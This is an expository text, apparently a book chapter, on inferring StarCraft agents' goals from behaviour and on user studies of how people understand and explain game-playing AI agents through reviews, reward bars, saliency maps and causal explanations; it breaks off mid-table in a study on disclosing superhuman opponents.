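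Observers couldn't work out an agent's goals from its behavior alone, even if they knew what it would do in every possible situation of the game. The best-known demonstration comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses the ordinary problem of finding a policy for a given reward. It starts with a policy and looks for a reward that would make that policy the best one.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards qualify. In every state *s*, the action π(s) that the policy chooses must lead to at least as much expected future reward as any alternative action *a*:

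Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a)

Here Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the given action and then follows its policy. Many rewards satisfy these conditions, and a reward of zero for everything always does, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added preferences, such as choosing a reward that makes the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives. These give a usable answer, but they come from the researchers and not from the behaviour.

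Less trivial cases come from reward shaping, in which designers add rewards during a task to speed up learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′*, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole game, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out. If the potential is zero at the end of the game, only the starting state's potential is left, and that is the same for every policy. Ng and colleagues also proved that this is the only kind of addition that is safe for every environment.

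A game with three states shows how this affects goals. The agent starts with a standard base. It can attack at once, which ends the game, or build extra workers and then attack. Suppose it wins 60% of games if it attacks at once and 70% if it builds the workers first. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, its average rewards are 0.2 and 0.4. There is no discount (γ = 1), and the standard base and the finished game both have a potential of zero. The table shows the results when the base with extra workers has a potential of 0, 3 or −3.

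| Potential of extra workers | Reward for building them | Average reward for then attacking | Total | Average reward for attacking at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | −2.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| −3 | −3 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The first agent is rewarded only for the result. The second seems to value workers, and the third seems to dislike them but accept them for a later bonus. All three do best by building the workers and then attacking, so we couldn't tell them apart by watching any number of ordinary games. Changing the win rates wouldn't help either, because the two totals would still match the plain averages for winning and losing.

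A supporter of Dennett might say that these three agents have the same goal, described in different ways. That description holds only while the rules for ending the game stay the same. If the game stopped as soon as the workers were finished, and the agents could adapt to this, the second agent would build them for its 3 points. The other two would attack at once, since building would earn them 0 or −3 points.

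In *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) describes an agent's playing style as a projection of its beliefs, values and intentions. Even if that is right, the projection loses information, so observers can't recover the values from the style without further assumptions.

### Goals and mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the agent acts well, or nearly well, by its own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) dropped this assumption in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They split an agent into a reward, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, possibly badly. Observers see only the behaviour that the two produce together.

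Three different descriptions of an agent that builds extra workers fit every game it will ever play. It may want the workers and be good at getting what it wants. It may want to avoid them but always choose the worst action by its own standards. Or its planner may ignore the reward and build workers regardless, in which case the agent could want anything.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest description doesn't solve this problem. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces each pair of planner and reward. The absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour. A sensible description, such as "it wants to win but overestimates the danger of raids", is likely to be more complicated because it has to specify both a goal and a particular kind of mistake.

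To call the extra workers a mistake, we therefore have to assume what the agent's goal is, but we can only work out that goal by assuming which of its actions are mistakes. Professional players who call the surplus wasteful assume both that the agent wants what they would want from a mineral line and that it has miscounted.

People infer each other's intentions fairly well because they share many assumptions about what humans want and where they go wrong. With AlphaStar, knowledge of the training can replace some of these assumptions. Since DeepMind rewarded most of its agents only for winning, it is reasonable to assume that they were trying to win and were fairly good at it. This rules out absurd descriptions, such as that they were trying to lose and were perfectly bad at it. It doesn't show that each habit helped them win, since some habits may have come from imitation or from the extra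 rewards some agents received for particular units.

### Separating the explanations

Experiments could rule out some of the remaining explanations. Researchers could start a frozen agent from the same saved position many times and change one condition it can observe. In one version, the agent would already have seen its opponent lose all the units it could raid with. In another, each base would have six mineral clusters instead of eight, so workers beyond the eighteenth at a base would add almost no income. An agent might handle the second change because clusters run out in ordinary games.

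| Explanation | Opponent can't raid | Fewer mineral clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance against raids | Fewer extra workers | About as many spares as before |
| Extra income | No change | Stops at about 18 |
| Habit with no present purpose | No change | Same total as before |

If the agent builds fewer workers in the first test, Dennett's account supports saying that it keeps extra workers as insurance. Bratman's account does not yet support this, because the network may only have learned to order fewer workers when certain enemy units are missing. If the agent's behaviour doesn't change in either test, it may be following a habit, or it may have failed to recognise what the new conditions meant.

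Other comparisons would show where a habit came from. If the network that had only imitated humans already built as many extra workers, the league didn't create the habit. DeepMind describes the strategy as emerging after agents gave up early rushes, which is some evidence against simple copying. But the league could still have revived something that a few humans did. To check this, researchers could train a second league in which no agent raids workers and see whether the surplus still appears.

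It is unclear whether people should build extra workers too. The poster who suggested the insurance explanation proposed training agents at several speed limits. If they all built extra workers, the strategy probably wouldn't depend on superhuman control of stalkers. Professionals seem to have decided against it. One commenter who followed the GSL, a leading Korean league, counted 1,003 games between the AlphaStar broadcast and the end of 2020, and knew of none in which a player had built extra workers as protection against raids.

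## Studies of people watching and assessing an agent

The people who argued about AlphaStar's extra workers chose which games to discuss, and nobody recorded what they had looked at or overlooked beforehand. Researchers at Oregon State University did record people as they tried to understand a StarCraft II player. The researchers wanted to know how people form a mental model, their own picture of how an agent works, and what sort of explanation would help.

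### Twenty players and a supposed AI

In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) had 20 students explore a replay in pairs so that they would talk as they worked. All had played StarCraft for at least ten hours, and none studied computer science. The replay showed a 16-minute game from a professional tournament between two human players, ByuL and Stats. The researchers renamed them "CPU1" and "Human" and told the students that one player was an unfinished AI with some flaws.

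The students could move around the map, pause, rewind, and open lists of each side's units and buildings. They wrote down every event they considered critical to the outcome. Afterwards the researchers played back a recording of the session and asked the students why they had looked where they did.

The students asked each other 202 questions, and 148 of them were about what was happening, such as "So he just killed a scout right?" Only 21 asked why a player had or hadn't done something. Penney and colleagues were surprised, because earlier research on other kinds of AI system had found "why" questions to be in great demand. About half of the 21 came after something unexpected. One student noticed a large group of units sitting in a corner and asked why the player hadn't sent them to fight. Two pairs asked no "why" questions and commented that the play was standard.

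These totals depend heavily on a few talkative people. Two pairs asked 140 of the 202 questions, and one of those pairs asked 13 of the 21 "why" questions. Without that pair, the share of "why" questions falls from 10% to 7%. The study is good evidence of what people ask aloud, but weaker evidence of what they want to know. The students may have kept some questions to themselves because they didn't expect their partner to know the answer, and a partner is much less likely to know why a player did something than what the player did. The researchers also counted "What the hell was that?" as a "what" question, although the student may well have wanted a reason.

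### What it cost to look

Penney and colleagues analysed the sessions with information foraging theory, which compares people searching for information to animals hunting for food. An animal leaves a place when it expects to do better elsewhere, even after allowing for the effort of getting there. People similarly weigh what they expect to learn in a new place against the time and trouble of going there. They have to decide before they arrive, so they rely on cues that can mislead them, such as a link on a web page or a cluster of moving dots on StarCraft's overview map.

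Programmers searching for a bug often follow a few long trails through the code, whereas StarCraft viewers can find most answers within a few clicks but must choose among many places whose contents keep changing. When the researchers asked students why they had moved to a particular place, the most common reason was to keep an eye on the game in general (65 of 141 cases). In another 29 cases, the students were checking whether something they had already seen had changed.

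Looking carefully took a long time. Three pairs hardly ever rewound the replay and finished in 21 to 30 minutes, but they ignored many events. Another pair rewound constantly and took 61 minutes, almost four times the length of the game, and one of them still complained, "I can't keep track of all of it!" Students also searched inefficiently. One pair made seven moves around the map to find out whether a player was building anything new, which they could have checked in a menu with two clicks.

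The students missed events that they themselves considered important. Eight of the ten pairs listed new bases among the critical decisions, but only one of them noted all eight bases that the players built. The researchers could identify what had distracted the students in nine cases, and in eight of these the distraction was units that were fighting or looked likely to fight. The base they missed most often was built late in the game, among hundreds of units and buildings, but some also missed one built after 90 seconds, when there were only 13 objects in the game.

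Students also called scouting critical, but they seldom noted any once the fighting had started, even though the players continued to scout. Missing this can easily lead a viewer to misread a player's intentions. For example, a viewer who doesn't see a scout fly over an enemy airbase may think that the player who then builds air defences has guessed well or is following a fixed plan.

Penney and colleagues could identify these omissions because the replay records when each base was built. It doesn't record why the players acted as they did, and the researchers didn't ask ByuL or Stats. The study therefore shows what the students noticed, but not whether they were right about the players' reasons.

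### What the false label can show

The students generally believed they were watching an AI. One said of a human player, "he must have been programmed to spam". Spamming usually means repeating commands much faster than necessary, as MaNa and other professionals often do. Another student noticed that the supposed AI sometimes behaved like a person, which was evidence against the label, but explained this by suggesting that it was "trying to act like a human".

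Both explanations are certainly wrong, because no program was playing. With a real agent, we could rarely be so sure. But Penney and colleagues give these remarks as examples and don't say how common they were. They also had no second group that watched the same game knowing both players were human, so we can't tell how much the label changed what students asked or noticed. Comparing questions about the "AI" with questions about the "human" might have helped, but the published totals combine them. The warning about flaws could also have encouraged students to see mistakes.

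More than a year before AlphaStar's first public match, the researchers couldn't find an agent that played well enough, so they used a human game. This limits what the study can show about agents. Professionals mostly play in ways that experienced viewers recognise, but agents often don't. Because the students asked "why" mainly when something surprised them, they might have asked it much more often about an agent that walled itself into its own base, as AlphaStar did online.

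### How professional commentators explain a game

In the same year, several of the same researchers studied shoutcasters, the professional live commentators on competitive video games. Shoutcasters can't hear their audience, so they have to guess what viewers want to know. In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) studied 16 commentators, working in pairs, across ten games from major tournaments in 2016 and 2017. They sorted the commentators' 1,024 explanations by the question each one answered. The table compares these questions with the students' questions. The commentators' column adds up to more than 100% because one explanation could answer several questions.

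| Question | Students' questions | Commentators' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening? | 73% | 58% |
| What could happen? | 8% | 37% |
| How should one play? | 4% | 23% |
| Was that a good move? | 4% | 11% |
| Why did the player do that? | 7% | 3% |
| Why didn't the player do that? | 3% | under 1% |

Penney and colleagues compared their students' questions with the commentary on two games in more detail. The questions and commentary matched most closely on the present state of the game. About 15% of the students' "what" questions were about specifics, such as which units an army contained, as were 18% of the commentators' "what" explanations. About 10% on each side concerned earlier events. The commentators talked about what might happen next and how to play well far more than the students asked about these things. This may be because predictions are entertaining, or because newcomers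 don't know enough to ask for advice.

The commentators almost always kept a list of what each player was building open. When a battle seemed about to start, they usually switched to a list of the units on each side, and when it ended they often checked the losses. They seldom looked at summary figures at other times. Like the students, they could miss things while watching a fight. One pair discovered only afterwards that a player had lost a base in a second battle elsewhere.

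Commentators normally see the whole map, which can make a sensible choice look foolish. They switched to one player's view 36 times, 29 of them to check what that player had learned from scouting. This habit helps in interpreting a player's decisions because it rules out reasons that depend on facts the player didn't have, though it doesn't reveal the player's reasons.

Commentators rarely explained why a player took an action. Dodge and colleagues suggest that this was because explaining takes time, since commentators would have to connect an earlier event with a present action while new events were happening. One commentator did this by saying that a Zerg player who had seen two enemy fighters would now build air defences. More often, commentators hinted at a reason. They might describe a new base as "really quick", which suggests that the player is prioritising the economy, or give a general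 rule, such as that a Zerg player who sees four enemy units approaching needs more soldiers and therefore fewer workers.

Such a rule explains a professional's decision quite well because professionals know the same rules, but it is riskier to apply to an agent. When MaNa saw AlphaStar's many gateways, he applied a sound rule about human players and expected an all-out attack, but none came.

The study shows what skilled explainers look at and talk about, but not whether the audience was satisfied or whether the commentators were right about the players. The players were people, so the researchers could have asked them whether the commentators were right, but only soon after the games.

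### Judging bots by playing against them

*Performance Evaluation Gaps in a Real-Time Strategy Game* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) compared people's judgements of how well bots play with the bots' results. The study used 18 of the best bots from five years of competitions in the original StarCraft. Its 45 participants were divided equally among novices, players of medium skill and experts. Each person played against six bots, for 270 games in all, and rated each bot from 1 to 5 on qualities such as decision-making, unit control, similarity to a human, and overall performance.

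The researchers then held a tournament of 9,450 games among the 15 bots that still ran on current software. The bots' win rates had almost no relation to their ratings for overall performance (a correlation of 0.05). Three versions of a bot called Skynet impressed people, but the two that could enter the tournament did badly. A bot called Overkill won often but received some of the lowest ratings. With only 15 bots, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.5 and 0.5, so the result rules out close agreement but not a moderate relationship.

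The win rates measure success against other bots, while the ratings describe how the bots played against people, so a mismatch between them doesn't show that people are bad judges of bots. A bot can win a tournament with an attack that other bots can't handle but any experienced person can. People won 237 of their 270 games, and the experts lost one of their 90. Comparing the ratings with the bots' results against people would be fairest, but 33 human losses spread over 18 bots are too few to rank the bots.

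Bots that scored high for decision-making almost always scored high for overall performance, similarity to a human, and managing a large economy and army, with correlations from 0.89 to 0.94. These abilities may go together, or people may have formed a general impression of each bot and given it similar scores for everything. In the second case, a low score for decision-making would be weak evidence about the bot's decisions in particular. Players of medium skill also gave lower scores on average (2.29) than novices and experts (both about 2.65).

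In their written comments, expert participants complained that bots scouted the enemy but then stuck to their original plan, and that they refused small losses even when a position was worth fighting for. Kim and colleagues attribute the second habit to the bots judging a battle only by the losses in it. That may be true, but they don't report checking it, which would be easy for some bots because the competition's archive includes their source code.

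### Reviewing an agent decision by decision

The Oregon State researchers later built their own agent and asked people to look for its mistakes. At first these reviewers could work however they liked, and their success varied widely, according to AIhub's *pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022). Alan Fern, one of the researchers, concluded that people need a structured process as well as good tools.

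The team adapted one from the United States Army, which has used After-Action Review since the 1970s to discuss training exercises. Soldiers usually go through a review as a group, whereas one person can carry out the AI version with the help of a facilitator. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, divide it into seven steps:

1. The facilitator explains the game and how the review will work.
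2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The assessor predicts what should happen in the next few rounds.
4. The assessor watches those rounds and describes what happened.
5. The assessor says why it happened and writes down anything good, bad or interesting. The facilitator then shows a diagram of the agent's calculations, and the assessor explains the agent's decision again.
6. The assessor says whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them, and what they would change.
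7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 until the end of the game, the assessor reviews the agent as a whole.

Assessors write down a prediction in step 3, which makes it harder for them to claim afterwards that they expected the outcome. This kind of hindsight may have influenced explanations of AlphaStar's games.

#### A game with a known decision procedure

Mai and colleagues used StarCraft II's map editor to make a simplified game called Tug of War. The map has two lanes, and each of the two players has a base at their end of each lane. In each of up to 40 rounds, the players spend minerals on buildings that produce marines, banelings or immortals, or on pylons that raise their income. Marines beat immortals, immortals beat banelings, and banelings beat marines. The units march and fight automatically, and a player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all the bases survive, the player with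 the weakest base loses.

The agent chooses its purchases by looking two rounds ahead. One neural network picks promising purchases, another predicts the state of the game after both players have bought something, and a third estimates the chance of winning from there. The agent assumes its opponent will make the most damaging reply. Suppose that buying banelings gives it a 70% chance of winning if the opponent buys marines, but 30% if the opponent buys immortals, while a mixture of units gives 50% against marines and 45% against immortals. The agent compares the two worst cases, 30% and 45%, and buys the mixture.

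The diagram assessors saw in step 5 showed part of this calculation, including the purchases the agent rated highest, the enemy's likely replies and the predicted results. The researchers therefore knew how far ahead this agent looked when it made a decision, which nobody knew about AlphaStar.

#### What the assessors said

Eleven students reviewed one game, stopping at every third decision. Many said the facilitator's questions kept their thinking organised, though some found them repetitive. The questions also influenced the kind of answer they gave. The researchers counted 122 ideas in response to questions about what should happen next, of which 71 concerned possible events, and 197 in response to questions about why the agent had acted as it did, of which 55 gave a reason for an action. People can evidently give reasons when asked, even if they seldom ask "why" themselves.

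Some of those reasons claimed too much. One student felt "certain" that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base, and another described "a whole game plan from the beginning". Mai and colleagues point out that the diagram couldn't have shown such a plan, because the agent looked only two rounds ahead. The students might still have predicted its play correctly. If the network that estimates the chance of winning gives higher estimates when the bottom base is weakened, the agent could attack that base round after round. On Dennett's account, it would then be reasonable to say that the agent was trying to destroy it. But the second student claimed that the agent had planned the whole game at the start, and its search didn't work that way.

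Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, added a second study in which 22 students reviewed the same decisions by the same agent. Some saw the full diagram, while others saw only the possible purchases with a score for each. Students with the full diagram made 48 comments that drew on it, compared with 20 from the other group. They could also identify specific errors in the agent's predictions. One wrote, "Prediction of marines was wrong." Students who saw only the scores mostly objected to the agent's strategy, for example because it hadn't spent all its minerals. Such objections may be correct, but they depend on the student's own idea of good play, much like the professionals' view that AlphaStar built too many workers.

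The 2021 article acknowledges that these two studies provide little or no evidence of whether the students' mental models were accurate. The researchers classified the students' remarks by how sophisticated they were, but a sophisticated remark can still be wrong. All 11 students in the first study reached the level of evaluating the agent. The groups were also too small for a reliable statistical comparison.

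#### Finding the agent's faults

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested accuracy more directly. They distinguish between a failure, which is a decision the assessor considers inadequate, and a fault, which is an error in the reasoning behind it. Faults are easier to establish than failures, which people can disagree about because there may be several good ways to play a round. For instance, an agent that expects damaged bases to recover is wrong, because bases never recover in this game.

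In a controlled experiment, one group used After-Action Review to look for an agent's faults and the other group looked without it. Both groups could watch the game and consult the full explanation of the agent's reasoning. The group that used the procedure found more of the faults, and a larger share of the faults it reported were real. Its members were more likely to find every one of the faults, and on average were almost six times as likely to find a given fault.

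This is much stronger evidence than the students' opinion that the procedure helped them, because the researchers compared two groups and checked their answers. The comparison doesn't show which part of the procedure helped. Khanna and colleagues suspect that asking people to label what they found also helped, by encouraging them to look for general patterns.

The experiment also depended on an agent whose forecasts people could read, so that an assessor could compare "the enemy will buy marines" with what the enemy then bought. AlphaStar's network produces probabilities for its next action and an estimate of the result, but no readable forecast of the opponent's next move. Assessors could still predict its actions and check their predictions against the replay, but they would have much less information to help them explain an error. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun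 and colleagues have since developed visual tools for reviewing agents in more complex environments.

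## Experiments on what people are told about an agent

After-Action Review gives people a better procedure for examining an agent. Other researchers have kept the procedure the same and varied what they told people about the agent, from charts of its predicted rewards to a statement that it is superhuman. If large groups watch the same agent and only this information differs, a difference in their answers probably comes from that difference.

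### Measuring what people understand

In a prediction task, people watch a game up to a certain point and say what the agent will do next. Researchers can score the answers against what the agent did, without deciding whether it had a plan. But people can predict correctly for the wrong reason or by guessing.

Researchers can also ask people to write a description of how the agent works, then score it against facts known to the agent's designers. This reveals more of a person's mental model, but the score depends on which facts the designers chose to reward. A third method is a questionnaire on which people rate how satisfying an explanation was or how much they trust the agent, usually from 1 to 5.

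These measures can give different results even if all of them work properly. Someone who knows that AlphaStar was trained to win may still be unable to predict whether it will order a worker or a stalker next, while someone who has noticed that it keeps ordering workers may predict well without knowing anything about its training. Trust is an even less direct measure of understanding, because people who come to understand a bad agent should trust it less.

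### Reward bars and saliency maps

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared two kinds of explanation in a simple strategy game they built. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants, and at each decision it must attack an object in one of them. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies, and loses points when it or its allies take damage. After destroying an object, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health. The round ends when the tank dies.

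Many agents learn a single Q-value, the expected total reward, for each action. These values show which action the agent rates highest, but not what the reward consists of. Anderson and colleagues' agent instead learned six predictions for each action: damage to enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities, and the destruction of each. The agent added the six together and chose the action with the highest total. A "reward bar" shows one of these predictions.

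The agent learned each prediction from experience. After every action it updated the prediction for reward type *c* by the rule

new Q_c(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q_c(s, a) + α · [R_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a′)]

Here R_c is the reward of that type the agent has just received, and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. The learning rate α was 0.1 and the discount factor γ was 0.9. Suppose the agent expects 60 points for destroying enemy forts if it attacks a certain fort. It attacks, destroys the fort for 100 points, and expects 50 more from its next action. The new estimate is 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 145, so the prediction moves a tenth of the way from 60 to 145 and becomes 68.5.

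The table shows invented bars for a choice between two enemy forts.

| Predicted points | Attack large fort | Attack small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy forts damaged | 70 | 40 |
| Enemy forts destroyed | 80 | 90 |
| Friendly forts damaged | −30 | −30 |
| Friendly forts destroyed | −10 | −10 |
| Towns or cities damaged | −5 | −5 |
| Towns or cities destroyed | −5 | −5 |
| Total | 100 | 80 |

The agent attacks the large fort. The totals alone would show a viewer only that it preferred this target by 20 points. The bars also show that it expects fewer points from destroying forts this way, but more from damaging them. The expected penalties are the same for both targets, so they don't affect the choice.

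The other explanation, a saliency map, shows how sensitive a prediction is to each object. The software changes one property of an object, for example by making a large fort small, turning an enemy into a friend, or altering its health by 30%. It then calculates the prediction again and takes the size of the difference:

saliency = | Q_c(changed situation) − Q_c(original situation) |

If the prediction falls from 80 to 50 when the fort becomes small, the fort's size has a saliency of 30 and appears as a bright patch. A rise from 80 to 110 would look the same, because the map doesn't show whether the prediction rose or fell.

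The researchers told participants that these maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall". This description is easy to remember but slightly misleading, because the network received the whole game map at once. An object appears bright if changing its properties would change the network's prediction, which does not necessarily reveal much about the network's real computation.

### What the four groups learned

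The experiment had 124 participants at Oregon State University. None studied computer science or had taken a course in AI, but 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw only the game. In about two hours, every participant went through the same 14 decisions. For each one, they predicted the agent's target before seeing its choice and any explanation.

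At the end, participants described how the agent worked. They earned 25 points for each of four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Subtler observations earned them a little extra, and errors lost them a little.

Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group. If the explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about five times in a thousand. The longer account, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), gives figures that imply a gap of about 23 points. The standard deviation within each group was about 31 points. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw both explanations would outscore a randomly chosen member of the control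 group about 70% of the time.

Either explanation may still help on its own. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who hadn't, those who had seen them scored significantly higher. The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result that could more easily be due to chance.

The scoring may also have favoured people who saw the bars. One of the four ideas was that the agent maximises its score, and the bars display predicted points. Of the 46 people who mentioned this idea, 36 had seen the bars. Some of them may have learned how to describe the agent without learning much about how it would behave.

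The reward bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. It almost never attacked its own side, yet it predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy. Anderson and colleagues called this "paranoia" and traced it to training, when the agent sometimes explored by acting at random and hit its allies. It still predicted penalties for these accidents after the random actions had stopped. Only eight people noticed the flaw, and all of them had seen reward bars. About half of all participants saw bars, so all eight would come from that half by chance only about once in 250 times.

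One of the eight wrote that the agent "appears to be afraid of what might happen". This person correctly identified the inflated penalties, but "afraid" suggests that the agent would avoid risks to its allies, whereas the penalties were left over from random actions it no longer took.

Of the 15 people who mentioned that the agent became reckless when it was about to die, ten had seen saliency maps. The maps may have helped them notice, but a split at least that favourable to the maps would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

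#### Better descriptions, worse predictions

The group that saw both explanations wrote the best descriptions, but its predictions were the worst of any group at three of the 14 decisions. The control group predicted best at those three decisions. At one of them, a member of the control group guessed correctly by picking the enemy with the lowest health. Someone who had seen both explanations reasoned that the agent attacks enemies with more health, so they chose another target and were wrong. The same reasoning would have earned marks in the written description, because the agent did generally prefer healthy targets.

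The results were different at other decisions. At four of them, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any help. At another, everyone who had seen only reward bars was wrong. No group's predictions improved over the session.

Some people tried to predict the agent's move by imagining its next explanation, such as which target would have the tallest bar. Those who had seen only reward bars did this often and mentioned the objects on the map less than the other groups. Anderson and colleagues found no clear evidence that this helped them predict.

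The explanations also took effort to use. People who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. People who saw both ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. They had more saliency maps to study than the group that saw only maps, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of combining explanations from the effect of having more to study.

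### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

A reward bar shows what an agent expects to gain from an action, but not how the action leads to that gain. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) tried to supply the steps in between. They used a reduced version of StarCraft II in which the agent had four actions and the explanations drew on nine facts about the game. They drew a graph by hand to show what affects what. Its main links are roughly as follows.

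| Action | What it increases | What the increase depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Build supply depots | Supply depots | Workers |
| Build barracks | Barracks | Workers |
| Train marines | Army units | Supply depots and barracks |
| Attack | Enemy units and buildings destroyed | Army units |

The software then estimated from the agent's training games how much each action changes each quantity. To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the software followed the links from that action to the reward. Depots allow a larger army, and a larger army destroys more enemy units and buildings. The software's explanation was that more depots would help the agent reach its goal of destroying more of the enemy. For longer chains, it gave only the first and last steps.

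To answer a "why not" question, the software compares the agent's situation with one in which the other action would have been the best choice. Suppose the agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 army units, and a viewer asks why it didn't build barracks. In the researchers' example, barracks would have been the best choice if the agent had three depots and everything else were the same. The software leaves out what the two situations share, so its answer is that the agent built a depot because it had too few of them for barracks to be the better choice.

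#### Prediction, satisfaction and trust

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 online workers in the United States and split them into four equal groups. On average, participants rated their StarCraft II experience at 2.02 out of 5. One group received causal explanations, and another received a more detailed version. A third group read only that an action was likely to increase some quantity, and the fourth got no explanation. Participants watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why" and "why not" questions about each. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips.

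A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, for a maximum of 16.

| Explanation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Likely increase only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal group did significantly better than the two lowest-scoring groups. The group given the detailed version did not, although its score was close to that of the group given the simpler one. When the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", the averages hardly changed, so people almost always guessed. The practical gain was modest, with the causal group getting about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, compared with 4.2 for people given no explanation.

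The causal group also rated its explanations more complete and satisfying than the group that read only about likely increases did. But it didn't rate its understanding significantly higher than the other groups did, even though it predicted better.

Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it wasn't a trustworthy player. If the agent wasn't trustworthy, an explanation that raised people's trust in it would have been harmful.

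### Explanations that refer to later events

Madumal and colleagues' follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), identifies an important weakness in the causal method. The method's equations describe how the game responds to actions, not how the agent chooses them. Its answers therefore explain why an action is a good idea, which may not be why the agent took it. The method could give the same explanation for a supply depot built by a program that had memorised a fixed build order.

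The researchers first studied how people themselves explain an agent's play. Thirty online workers watched a StarCraft II agent and wrote eight explanations each. They mostly mentioned the agent's actions and facts about the game, such as the number of barracks. Next most often, they mentioned something the agent would do later. For example, one person wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could then train soldiers to attack.

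Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which one event makes a second possible and the second causes a third. For example, rain leaves water on a road, and the water freezes and causes an accident the next day. The researchers built explanations with the same structure and called them "distal" because they refer to a more distant action.

To produce distal explanations, the software trains a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, to copy the agent's choices. A second network predicts which later action the current one will enable. When the agent trains marines, the old explanation is that it does so to get more army units and destroy the enemy. The distal explanation adds that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units, and that training marines enables it to attack.

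The decision tree correctly predicted 97% of the agent's actions in the reduced StarCraft II game, but it could reach the same choices for different reasons. The agent also hadn't learned an explicit model of how its actions change the game. Training marines made an attack possible, but that doesn't show that the agent trained them in order to attack.

The researchers tested the explanations on 90 online workers, whose self-rated StarCraft II experience averaged 1.47 out of 5. Each person did three tasks, with a different kind of explanation for each. In the battle and rescue tasks, they predicted the agent's next action. In the building task, they chose the action that would best help the agent.

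| Task | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle | 38% correct | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations did better than no explanation in all three tasks, but they did significantly better than causal explanations only in the building task, where structures had to be completed in order. Explaining what an action makes possible is especially useful there because it is close to an instruction about what to build next. This helps someone working with an agent, but the result is weaker evidence about how well people can predict what the agent will do on its own.

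### Explaining agents in small battles

Researchers have also tested explanations of agents in SMAC, the StarCraft test of small battles without an economy. In *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) hid one object at a time from an agent and measured how much the probabilities of its actions changed. Their system finds the object that most affects a decision and the object that the decision most affects. It then puts both into a template sentence in which the agent observed the first object and so acted to change the second.

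The phrase "in order to" implies a purpose, which this method cannot establish. If a marine's attack draws fire away from a wounded ally, the system may report that the marine attacked to protect the ally. But the method finds an effect of the attack, and an action can have effects that played no part in its selection. One developer said that the explanations truthfully reflected the agents' "real decision-making process" because they mentioned concentrating fire on one enemy. Concentrating fire is a well-known tactic, so the explanations may have seemed true mainly because a good player would say the same thing.

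In a more demanding test, Wu and colleagues also had participants replace one of the agents and fight alongside the others. These teams won 65.2% of their games after participants had used the new system, and 51.5% after they had used an older method that imitates explanations written by people. The study had only 14 participants, half of them developers of such agents. Each participant used both systems, so practice could explain part of the difference if most of them used the new one second.

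In *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Wai, Geng and colleagues (2024) shortened long records of SMAC battles into brief lists of moves and attacks. In an online survey, people watched games with and without these summaries and rated them for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction. Wai and colleagues report overall agreement of 87% for a battle between siege tanks and 83% for a more complicated mission. They don't give the number of participants, and they didn't ask anyone to predict anything. The summaries describe what the agents did but not why, so even a perfect rating wouldn't show that people understood the agents' reasons.

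### Telling players that their opponent is superhuman

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure*, tested an explanation as short as a label. They told some people that their StarCraft II opponent had superhuman abilities and let others play a superhuman opponent without knowing this. A third condition used a human-level opponent. The earlier study that labelled a human player as an AI had no comparison group.

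In the experiment, 32 people rated fairness, trust and hostility from 1 to 5. Trust meant being willing to play the opponent again or to rely on it for advice. The table gives the participants' average ratings of the superhuman opponent.

| Player's skill | Fairness, not told | Fairness, told | Trust, not told | Trust, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 3.50 | 2.20 | 3.50 | 4.80 |
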